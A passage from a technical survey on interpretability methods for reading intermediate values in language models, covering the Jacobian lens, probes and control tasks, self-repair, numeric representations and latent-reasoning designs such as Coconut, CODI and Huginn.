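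Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64, but small overlaps add up. If 100 concepts are active at equal strength, together they shift the reading for any other concept by about 10/64, or 0.16. A lens that checks 100,000 words will then probably show at least one absent word at a strength of about 0.7, compared with about 1 for the words that are present. Real directions are not random, so the actual interference could be smaller or larger.

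The Jacobian lens has one vector for each word in the vocabulary, which is more vectors than the stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum of lens vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* handles this by looking for a short list of vectors with positive weights, since only a few seem to be strongly active at a time. But the limit on the list's length is somewhat arbitrary, and the shortest list can be wrong. In the example with three arrows, the shortest list would be "30" in both cases.

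### Values that have no single word

A lens that outputs single tokens cannot output a value that takes several. If a model squares 42, for example, the lens usually cannot show the result, because most vocabularies have no single token for 1,764. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested how much of a long number a small Llama model keeps in one vector. They took numbers of two to six tokens in news text and tried to recover every token from the vector at the last token. A probe designed for numbers recovered the second-to-last token with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for the token five places before the last.

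On the same task, the tuned lens reached only about 50 percent and recovered nothing from more than two pieces back. Someone using only that lens would have concluded that the model had dropped most of the number.

Half-finished lemmas are even harder to decode. Suppose a model has worked out that 2³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 77. A lens might show "30", "77", "remainder" and "1", but not how they fit together, or whether the model has established the fact or is still testing it. Extending the Jacobian lens to phrases of several tokens would help with names such as "prime number", but a list of names would still leave out the lemma's structure.

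### Numbers as points on circles

Even a number that has its own token may not look like that token inside the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a point on a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

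The matrix C maps nine coordinates into the residual stream. The first grows with the number, and the other eight place it on four circles. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at 216°, the same place as 6, 16 and 26. On the circle with period 100, it sits at 129.6°, close to 35 and 37. Reading only the period-10 circle reveals that the number ends in 6, while reading only the period-100 circle gives its rough size.

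The model can add numbers by rotating around a circle, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the circle with period 100, 7 and 5 are at 25.2° and 18°, which add up to 43.2°, the position of 12.

To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted helix instead of the real vector. In GPT-J, patching in the real vector for *a* raised the score of the correct sum by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, and the nine directions in which the vectors varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the score less than the nine directions did (5.16 against 6.65), so a model that solves the running example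 by computing 12 × 1.5 may use some other structure as well. They also could not isolate how the MLPs turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

Other experiments have found different shapes. An article from the University of Chicago describes a model trained to multiply in which the digits form a pentagonal prism, also built from wave patterns. Researchers dispute whether models place numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the scale is logarithmic, but that short stretches of it are straight enough for linear probes to work. On a logarithmic scale, 35 and 36 are much closer together than 5 and 6, so small disturbances distort readings of larger numbers more.

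Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models and found that they shared the same 63 strongest frequencies, which is some good news for anyone building a reader. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that such wave patterns are universal, but that whether a linear probe can separate the numbers depends on the training data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser. The probe's own training data matters too. Probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained on ordinary text also worked on bare arithmetic, but those trained on bare arithmetic did poorly on ordinary text.

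### Codes that change and values that move

A model can represent the same value in different directions at different layers. If layer 10 represents "36" as the direction (1, 0) and layer 20 represents it as (0, 1), a probe trained at layer 10 would find nothing at layer 20, although the value is still there. The logit lens decodes every layer using the output layer's directions, so it does badly in early layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for average changes between layers, but its readings are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

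The code for numbers that appear in the text changes less across layers than this example suggests. Štefánik and colleagues found that a probe trained at one layer of a small Llama model worked well at nearly all the others, except the first and last layers, which spread the information over many more directions. The probes decoded numbers the model had been given, so the experiment does not establish that the code is equally stable for values the model has to compute, which may exist in only a few layers.

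Values also move between positions. When GPT-J adds, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both operands to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then compute the sum there, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an output word. A probe at the second operand's position could therefore miss the sum, and a word-based lens at the last token may detect it only several layers after the model has computed it.

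The layer where a value is easiest to read may not be the one where the model depends on it most. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that in every pretrained model tested, probe accuracy peaked several layers above the one where deleting the value did the most damage. With Pythia models, an experimenter may also train a probe on one vector and unknowingly edit a different one, because a standard library returns the last layer's vector after an extra normalisation step.

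### Redundant paths

Suppose a two-entry vector stores a yes-or-no value y in both entries, as (y, y), and a probe uses the first. Deleting the first entry leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second. The model also fails if its later layers use the first entry, but its output stays the same if they use the second. Jiang uses this example to argue that neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still in the vector.

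Jiang's trained models, which tracked a running state such as the nesting depth of brackets or whether the number of ones so far was odd, behaved in this way. After Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found, a retrained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept training probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe could beat guessing, though this removes only what a linear probe can read. Deleting all the directions found this way reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent.

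Whole components can also be redundant, such as the backups that can hide the effect of a patch. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this self-repair for entire attention layers. In a well-studied case, GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

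Normalisation alone can cause some self-repair. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, and a head that contributes 0.5 is deleted. The residual stream is then slightly shorter, so the final normalisation scales up what remains. If it scales by 2 percent, the score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this effect. They deleted individual heads in several models and found that the repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes overshot.

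Researchers disagree about whether backup heads are idle before the main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on an intact model cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from a useless component, so they measure how much more each head matters after this removal. In GPT-2 Small, this measure ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

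Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They reduced a signal gradually and measured the contribution E of a later component:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 normally and +1 when the signal is removed. The component was already opposing the signal, and removing the signal only made this visible. Of 81 components in four models, 68 responded to the signal in this way, 52 as counterweights and 16 as reinforcements. Seven of ten heads tested in GPT-2 Small were also counterweights. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes only from true-or-false judgements and the task with Mary and John.

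In a chain of arithmetic, a model could compute 36 both as 12 × 3 and as 7 × 3 + 5 × 3. If a tester deletes the 12 and the final answer doesn't change, the model may still have been using the 12, because the second route can produce 36 without it. The tester could resolve this by deleting both routes, but would have to know that the second one exists.

### Vectors trained only to be useful

In an ordinary forward pass, the residual stream has to end in a form that the output layer can turn into words, whereas a latent token only has to be useful to the next pass.

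Suppose, as a simplification, that the next pass begins by multiplying the latent token v by a matrix A. Training could just as well have produced a rotated token Rv and a matrix AR⁻¹, because AR⁻¹Rv = Av. The two versions would give identical answers, but even if v resembled the word "36", Rv might resemble nothing in the vocabulary. Training that rewards only correct answers would not favour the readable version. Real models have less of this freedom if the same layers must also process ordinary words.

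Coconut and CODI both learn from written reasoning as well as answers. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Coconut starts from a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps with latent tokens one at a time. CODI learns to match an internal state of a model that reasons in text. Both training methods may push the latent tokens towards something like language, so techniques that can read these tokens may not work on models trained without written solutions.

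A latent token may also contain little information about the answer. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained probes on five versions of a model with latent tokens to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures. The probes beat a control with random labels by less than 10 percentage points at the position where the latent tokens feed back into the model, and by more than 25 at another position.

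### How reading errors multiply

If a tool decodes each step correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets two steps right 0.9² = 81 percent of the time, ten steps 35 percent of the time, and twenty steps 12 percent of the time. It would need an accuracy of about 96.6 percent per step to get all twenty right half the time.

A tool's errors on different steps are probably not independent. It might read every step correctly on 90 percent of problems and none on the rest. Or it might misread exactly one step in every ten-step chain, and so never get a whole chain right. Average accuracy per step is 90 percent in both cases, so testers should also report how often a tool gets the entire chain right.

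Checking the arithmetic can catch some mistakes. Suppose the problem is to multiply 12 by 3 and then subtract 6, and a tool reads 12, 37 and 30 from the activations. The 37 doesn't fit, because 12 × 3 is 36. But a tester who corrects it to 36 has worked that value out from the problem rather than read it from the activations.

The model could also have made the mistake. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which models get long additions wrong by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary. If the model had reached 37 and continued from there, its next values should have been 31 and 15.5. If they are still 30 and 15, a faulty reading is more likely, although the model may have reached them by another route.

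### Chance matches and shuffled problems

Longer chains also give a tester more opportunities to find a sensible-looking solution by chance. If each of six latent tokens offers ten candidate words, there are a million possible sequences. Even if only one in 10,000 looked like a sensible solution, a tester could expect to find 100.

Fixing the answer key in advance makes accidental matches much less likely, but they can still happen. Suppose any given number has a 10 percent chance of appearing among the ten words at each position. The chance of finding particular numbers in the right order across the six positions is then about 1.6 percent for three numbers and 11 percent for two. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* uses a set of school word problems with up to ten accepted solutions each. If each of ten solutions had a 1.6 percent chance of matching by accident, the chance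 that at least one did could be as high as 16 percent.

Testers can estimate the rate of accidental matches by shuffling the problems and comparing each set of readings with another problem's key. If a tool finds a full match on 60 percent of problems with the right keys and 15 percent with the wrong ones, the baseline is 15 percent. This works better than assuming that each digit has a 10 percent chance of matching by accident, since some digits are more common than others. For example, the products of one-digit numbers start with 1 more often than with 9.

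The wrong keys should come from problems with the same number of steps and numbers of similar size. Otherwise, a tool could beat the baseline just by detecting that a problem involves small numbers. Even with well-matched keys, shuffling does not rule out confabulation based on the question. A tool that recovers the question from the activations, solves it and reports the steps will still match the right key far more often than the wrong one.

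### Control tasks for probes

Control tasks, which catch probes that memorise, come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In the control, each word had one of the 45 labels at random, the same wherever it appeared. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
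|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have memorised almost everything. In the running example, a control task could replace the sum of each pair of operands with a fixed random number, such as 31 for 7 and 5. A large probe can easily memorise these labels, because there are only 81 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 9. Leaving some pairs out of the training data prevents this, since a probe cannot look up a random label it has never seen.

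Control tasks still catch false findings. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read the colour of objects from vectors that can steer a model towards a task. On one Llama model, the correct colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for random labels. Without this control, the colour would have seemed readable in all six models tested.

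The choice of control depends on what else the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states in a chain of thought lead to a correct answer. Since success rates differ between positions, a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To control for this, the experimenters shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control. A tester probing a ten-step calculation could use the same method to account for accuracy that comes only from position, for example because step nine usually has a larger number than step two.

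*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is unlike natural language. A word such as "love" always gets the same label, whether it is a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method other tests had rated highly selective scored 74.48 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method. The paper concludes that success on random labels doesn't prove the probe learned them unaided, since the model's vectors may already contain information that helps. In arithmetic, for example, copies of 7 and 5 in the activation would make a random label for that pair easier to learn.

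In a deterministic model, the input determines every activation. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that hidden states cannot contain new information, and that researchers should ask how the model represents, organises and uses the input. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input.

Such results can be hard to interpret, as division shows. In one of Štefánik and colleagues' tests, a model answered only 5.9 percent of division problems correctly. Yet in 94.4 percent of the cases it got wrong, a probe on at least one layer produced the right result. The model may have computed the result and then failed to output it, or the probe may have done the division itself from the copied operands. Counting a success at any layer also gives the probe many chances to be right. A random-label control would not settle this, because a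 probe that cannot fit random labels, which follow no rule, could still learn to divide.

More sequential steps can make it easier to tell whether the model or the decoder computed a result. A linear probe can add two operands copied into the activations, but it cannot square a number twenty times and take the remainder each time. If the probe decodes the twentieth result correctly on new problems, the model must have done most of the computation, provided there is no shortcut or repeating pattern to exploit. This argument is much weaker for an activation verbaliser, which is a language model and can do several steps itself.

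## Reading intermediate values inside one forward pass

Much early work on silent reasoning used two-hop questions, where the hidden value is a name instead of a number. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied queries such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". Models tended to work out the performer, John Lennon, in early layers and the spouse in later ones. When a model got the answer wrong, copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one often corrected it. This suggests the second lookup had started too late, after the layers that could supply the fact.

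In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues mapped one such chain in more detail with an attribution graph, which shows how features in a model's activations influence one another to produce a particular output. They prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features that push the model to name a capital, which led to "Austin". To build such a graph, researchers have to train a large dictionary of features and work out what the relevant ones mean. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that requires neither step.

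### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the logit lens, it accounts for changes between layers in the direction that represents a value. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the output layer translates (1, 0) as "36" and (0, 1) as "30". If layer 20 stores 36 as (0, 1) and the later layers swap the two entries, the model outputs "36", but the logit lens at layer 20 shows "30". The J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers. Here that matrix swaps the entries, so the J-lens shows "36".

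The later layers of a real model act differently on every prompt, so no single matrix can reproduce them. The J-lens uses an average. If you change one entry of the residual stream very slightly at layer ℓ and position t, the final residual stream changes a little at position t and at later positions t′. A Jacobian is the table of all these effects, one for each pair of a starting entry and a final entry. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 text excerpts of 128 tokens each:

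J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all excerpts and all t′ ≥ t

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

W and norm are the same as in the logit lens. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the second formula would be the logit lens.

Averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8". In most other texts it doesn't, but it may make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. Suppose that in ten of the 1,000 excerpts the effect on "8" is 1, and in the other 990 it is 0, while the effect on "spider" is 0.2 in all of them. The averages are 0.01 and 0.2, so the lens labels this direction "spider".

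Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words. The J-lens found those words most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and substantial on order-of-operations problems. It still beat both other lenses when averaged over as few as ten excerpts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Its developers consider this an advantage, because the tuned lens predicts the output best and tends to skip the intermediate steps.

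### The J-space and the coordinate swap

Each token's lens vector is a row of the matrix W · J(ℓ). The J-space is the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. A real activation's J-space part is the closest such sum, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting it.

In the middle layers, about 25 J-space vectors are active at a typical position, and they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. The J-space is not a separate compartment of the model or a fixed set of dimensions, though its name may suggest one. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful readings from about 38 percent of the way up the layers. Above about 92 percent, it mostly shows the word the model is about to output.

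To test whether a model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the lens vectors for the two words, for example "spider" and "ant". Multiplying the activation h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c, the amount of each vector in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7), with the 7 unchanged because it belongs to neither word. The experimenters make this swap at every token position in a range of layers, then let the model finish.

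### Three operations, in order

The experiment closest to the running example used the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly with 49. The intermediate values are 21 and 42. At the last token, 21, 42 and 49 are absent from the lens's top readings for roughly the first third of the model, then rise in the ranking together. They separate around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place (Gurnee and colleagues number layers as percentages of the model's depth). The top reading becomes 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

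The experimenters then checked these layers with a form of patching that does not use the lens. They averaged the activations from many prompts in which the first sum was some other number, such as 30, and subtracted the average from prompts in which it was 21. Adding this difference at a single layer should make the model continue from 30 and answer 67. Such patches flipped the answer at around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. Patches for the second value worked at around layer 79, and patches for the answer itself worked only in the last few layers. Two different methods therefore gave the same depths for the values. Averaging over many pairs of operands also makes it less likely that the patch only carried a copied 4 or 17.

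Swapping intermediate values in Sonnet 4.5 shows how the model uses each one. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same 63 led to two different answers, each correct given which value it replaced, so the swaps did not merely push the model towards outputting some number.

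The model also seems to have combined "* 2" into a single idea before using it, because the word "doubled" appeared in the lens output. When the experimenters swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the model answered 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Checking only for the intermediate values 21 and 42 would have missed this idea.

By contrast, the lens showed the result of the first addition, 21, but almost nothing of the addition itself. Replacing the lens vector for either 4 or 17 hardly changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition happens outside the J-space. In their attribution graph, whose nodes are lens vectors, most of the influence on the answer passed through the remainders, which the lens can't identify.

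Intermediate values can also appear at tokens unrelated to the problem. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". When the model also had to keep citrus fruits in mind, the computed answer reached the lens's top five in 72 percent of responses, down from 95 percent. The fruit and the answer rarely appeared at the same token, so a tester who reads only one position could easily miss the arithmetic.

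### How much of the reasoning passes through the J-space

The swaps on two-hop questions described earlier redirected 54 to 70 percent of answers, which shows that a fact's lens vector can influence the answer. But the model might represent the fact mostly in other directions, and those directions could influence the answer more.

To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each middle fact without using the lens. For China, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the middle facts. They split the result into its J-space part, which explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and the remainder. Then they ran the swap with each part on 90 two-hop questions:

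| What the experimenters swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The plain lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The small part therefore accounted for most of the effect. Most of the 28 percent came from later layers using the remainder to write the new fact into the J-space. Preventing this reduced the figure to 6 percent.

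Removing J-space content also had a selective effect. At each position, the experimenters deleted the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and pick answers out of a passage. On school word problems, the model coped with the deletions much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. One would expect this if writing takes over work that the J-space otherwise does.

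Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) attributes the J-space's influence partly to its connections. Far more of the model's components read from and write to lens vectors than ordinary directions, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. A result represented by lens vectors is available to many later steps at once. For example, the same replacement of France's lens vector with China's led the model to give the correct answers for China to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency.

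### Why numbers are harder

In the wider test with four kinds of concept, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total from 76 to 101 successes out of 192. Most failures occurred where the activation contained little of the original word's lens vector before the swap, and number words had the least.

The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in directions that the lens vectors don't match. The second explanation would fit the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, since a point on several circles doesn't have to line up with any single word's lens vector.

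Neither explanation can hold for every task, because the swaps of 21 and 42 worked. Swaps also worked in an experiment where Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose lines were about 46 characters long. When asked only to continue the passage, the model broke its lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the first letter of the character count, it answered "F", for forty-six, and numbers appeared at many positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to "S" but did not move the line breaks in the continuation task.

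The model apparently keeps the count in two forms and uses the J-space only when the question requires it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model uses the J-space when it has to pass a result to a step that the prompt specifies, but not in well-practised routines. They can't yet predict whether a new task will use it. So if the lens failed to show 36 in the running example, the model might still have computed it.

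### Why the evidence persuades Neel Nanda

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work, including Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal mechanisms of models. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) argues that a problem with several serial steps needs intermediate results, which layers can pass on only through the residual stream. If many parts of the model produce or use the same result, it makes sense for them all to represent it with the same direction. Nanda therefore expected models to have some kind of working memory, but how well the J-lens reads it was an open question.

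The two-hop swaps have a simpler explanation, without a working memory. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It could have one direction for everything French and another for capital cities, and get "Paris" by adding them, without first identifying the country as France. Swapping France for China would then change the answer only because it replaced the French direction with a Chinese one.

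Nanda thinks the layers at which the swaps work are evidence against this simpler explanation. If "France" and "Paris" were just two expressions of one concept, Frenchness, swapping either one should work about equally well at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, as reported earlier, swaps of the hidden fact worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. But in Nanda's tests on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the simpler explanation may be right for those prompts.

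Nanda also found the arithmetic convincing, because the values appeared in the expected order and a method that doesn't use the lens found the same layers. However, the charts include only 25 evenly spaced layers, and 21 and 42 are just two measured layers apart, so the boundary between them may be more gradual than it looks.

An intermediate value can also be a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" as Sonnet 4.5's planned ending for the next line, and the model wrote "the coming fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" produced "the morning light". The model must have used the planned last word to choose the word before it, which is hard to explain if the lens only predicts upcoming text.

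### Where the lens should miss things or mislead

Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts that have no token of their own, such as twenty-two in a model with single-digit tokens. The clean sequence of 21, 42 and 49 depended on a vocabulary in which each of these numbers is a single token.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the model's activations just before that word, and turned the average into a vector. When the hidden step was photosynthesis, the J-lens showed only "phot", while the template lens showed the whole word. Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of their names did not. However, someone has to list the words in advance, and the template lens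 sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

Nanda also expects false positives, since averaging over general text is a crude way to find a direction. Such errors matter more when changing activations than when reading them. Deleting a lens vector removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the vector's errors. Nanda advises using the lens to generate hypotheses about a model and confirming them in other ways. Better data on how often the lens gives false readings would help.

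### Finding variables and finding the algorithm

Even a perfect set of readings would leave out much of the computation. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the J-lens firmly in the first group. It can show that the model held 21 and later 42, but not how the model turned one into the other, beyond what one can infer by changing the values and watching the result. If the model adds by parallel paths, one for the rough size and one for the last digit, as Haiku did with 36 and 59, a correct reading of the sum reveals neither path.

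The distinction is not absolute, because one can apply the lens to a model's weights as well as its activations. Gurnee and colleagues examined features from transcoders, networks that approximate a model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. One feature is active when a sum ends in 95. The lens shows that its input side responds to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95, and that its output side favours 95. This describes a small piece of the algorithm, in which the model combines a rough size with a last digit. The analysis requires transcoders, so it is less simple than using the lens alone.

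Nanda and two students found another possible exception in Qwen3.6-27B. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". After a line of verse that read like prose, the lens showed these tokens first and then "song" or "poem". Suppressing them made the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. The tokens may stand for a procedure the model is about to run. Nanda calls these results preliminary, because suppressing any direction can damage a model in ways unrelated to the direction's meaning.

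### How few steps the examples contain

The spider question and the other questions in the two-hop tests each have one hidden value. The arithmetic prompt has two, 21 and 42, before the answer. Gurnee and colleagues present it as a single example and do not report how often the lens recovers a whole sequence like this. The running example, ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2, has three hidden values, and a five-hop question like those Subramani put to GPT-6 Astra has four.

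Longer chains would also leave less room between the values. In Opus 4.5, the first result reached the top of the lens at layer 71 and the second at layer 79. If each further result took another eight layers, the third would arrive at layer 87 and the fourth at layer 95, where the lens mostly shows upcoming output. A model could still compute longer chains by starting earlier or doing some steps at earlier positions, but success with two hidden values is weak evidence of success with ten.

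### Other models and later criticism

The basic effect also appears in a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. *J-Space* repeated the spider demonstration on it with the new lens and reports that "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed nothing relevant until after layer 26. This test used only one prompt and did not include a swap.

Nanda's group reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted on only 25 excerpts. They also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B on four excerpts, which took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs, and it seemed to work reasonably well. Outside researchers can therefore try the method on most open models, provided the test problems are easy enough for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning.

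*J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens ranked the correct answer in the thousands in many layers and in the top ten only in the last layer, where the logit lens ranked it first. However, this test measured how well the lens predicts the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the lens to be worst at that. The test doesn't show whether GPT-2 forms intermediate values that the lens could find.

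Other researchers have used the lens but drawn weaker conclusions from it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for carried digits while Olmo 3 7B worked through additions in writing, with a sample of 30 carries from 23 problems. The paper treats the readings as descriptions of what an activation makes the model more likely to say, not as evidence that the model used the carry.

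*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines why the method works. Nanda had suggested that a tiny change to an activation is too small to set off further lookups, so the Jacobian reflects what the activation already contains, whereas a regression such as the tuned lens also captures what the model will compute later. But Yan and colleagues prove that if activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the best linear regression from an activation to the average of the current and later final states, so the choice between derivatives and regression can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference may come from the lenses' different targets, since the tuned lens predicts only the next token. Nanda reports that in Anthropic's comparisons, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only mildly better than the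 logit lens.

On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error of the average Jacobian grows with distance from the output. This may explain why readings from early layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the effects in the average. A lens built from only the strongest 10 to 20 percent of positions was significantly better at finding intermediate concepts.

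A lens aimed at a distant layer can be badly misleading, as work on looped models shows. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which has four loops. A lens aimed at the end of the last loop showed only punctuation during the first three. With lenses aimed at the end of each loop, the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" produced words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. For 47 + 38, these lenses showed "eighty" by the end of the second loop, but the answer settled only in the fourth.

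Ouro's training makes the state at the end of every loop readable as output words. Wang and Reid found that each loop converts its results into that form, and the next loop rebuilds its own version from them. Swapping one concept for another therefore has to continue through all the remaining loops, or the model tends to restore the original concept.

Huginn, which ran its middle layers 16 times in these tests, behaved differently. For the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third loop to the end. The model was working out the answer repeatedly rather than storing it early and keeping it. Huginn feeds the question back in at every loop, and when Wang and Reid replaced the question partway through, the old answer faded within about two loops and the model answered the new one.

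## Reading reasoning that passes from step to step as vectors

Most experiments on reading latent tokens have used two designs, Coconut and CODI, usually on small models trained for the purpose.

### How Coconut, CODI and Huginn work

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the residual stream after the last layer at one position directly as the input at the next:

input(k + 1) = h(final, k)

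A marker starts the latent reasoning, the model produces a fixed number of latent tokens (usually six), and a second marker makes it answer in words.

Each stage of training replaces another written step with one or two latent tokens. The trainers score only the remaining words, so nothing specifies what a latent token should contain. But a token that replaces "7 + 5 = 12" has to help the model write "12 × 3 = 36" next, and storing the 12 is an obvious way to do that.

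CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model writes out a solution and then answers. As the student, it answers after a series of latent tokens. A third term pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at the token just before the answer:

loss = student's loss + teacher's loss + δ × |h(student) − h(teacher)|

The number δ sets the strength of the pull, and the pull changes only the student's side. CODI also sends each vector through a small trained network before feeding it back in.

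Huginn, the looped model, starts its loop from random noise. In each round, its four looped layers combine the current state with the question. Geiping and colleagues trained this 3.5-billion-parameter model from scratch to predict text, and varied the number of loops at random. Unlike the latent tokens of Coconut and CODI, Huginn's loops never stood in for written steps during training.

### Finding the 8 and the 16

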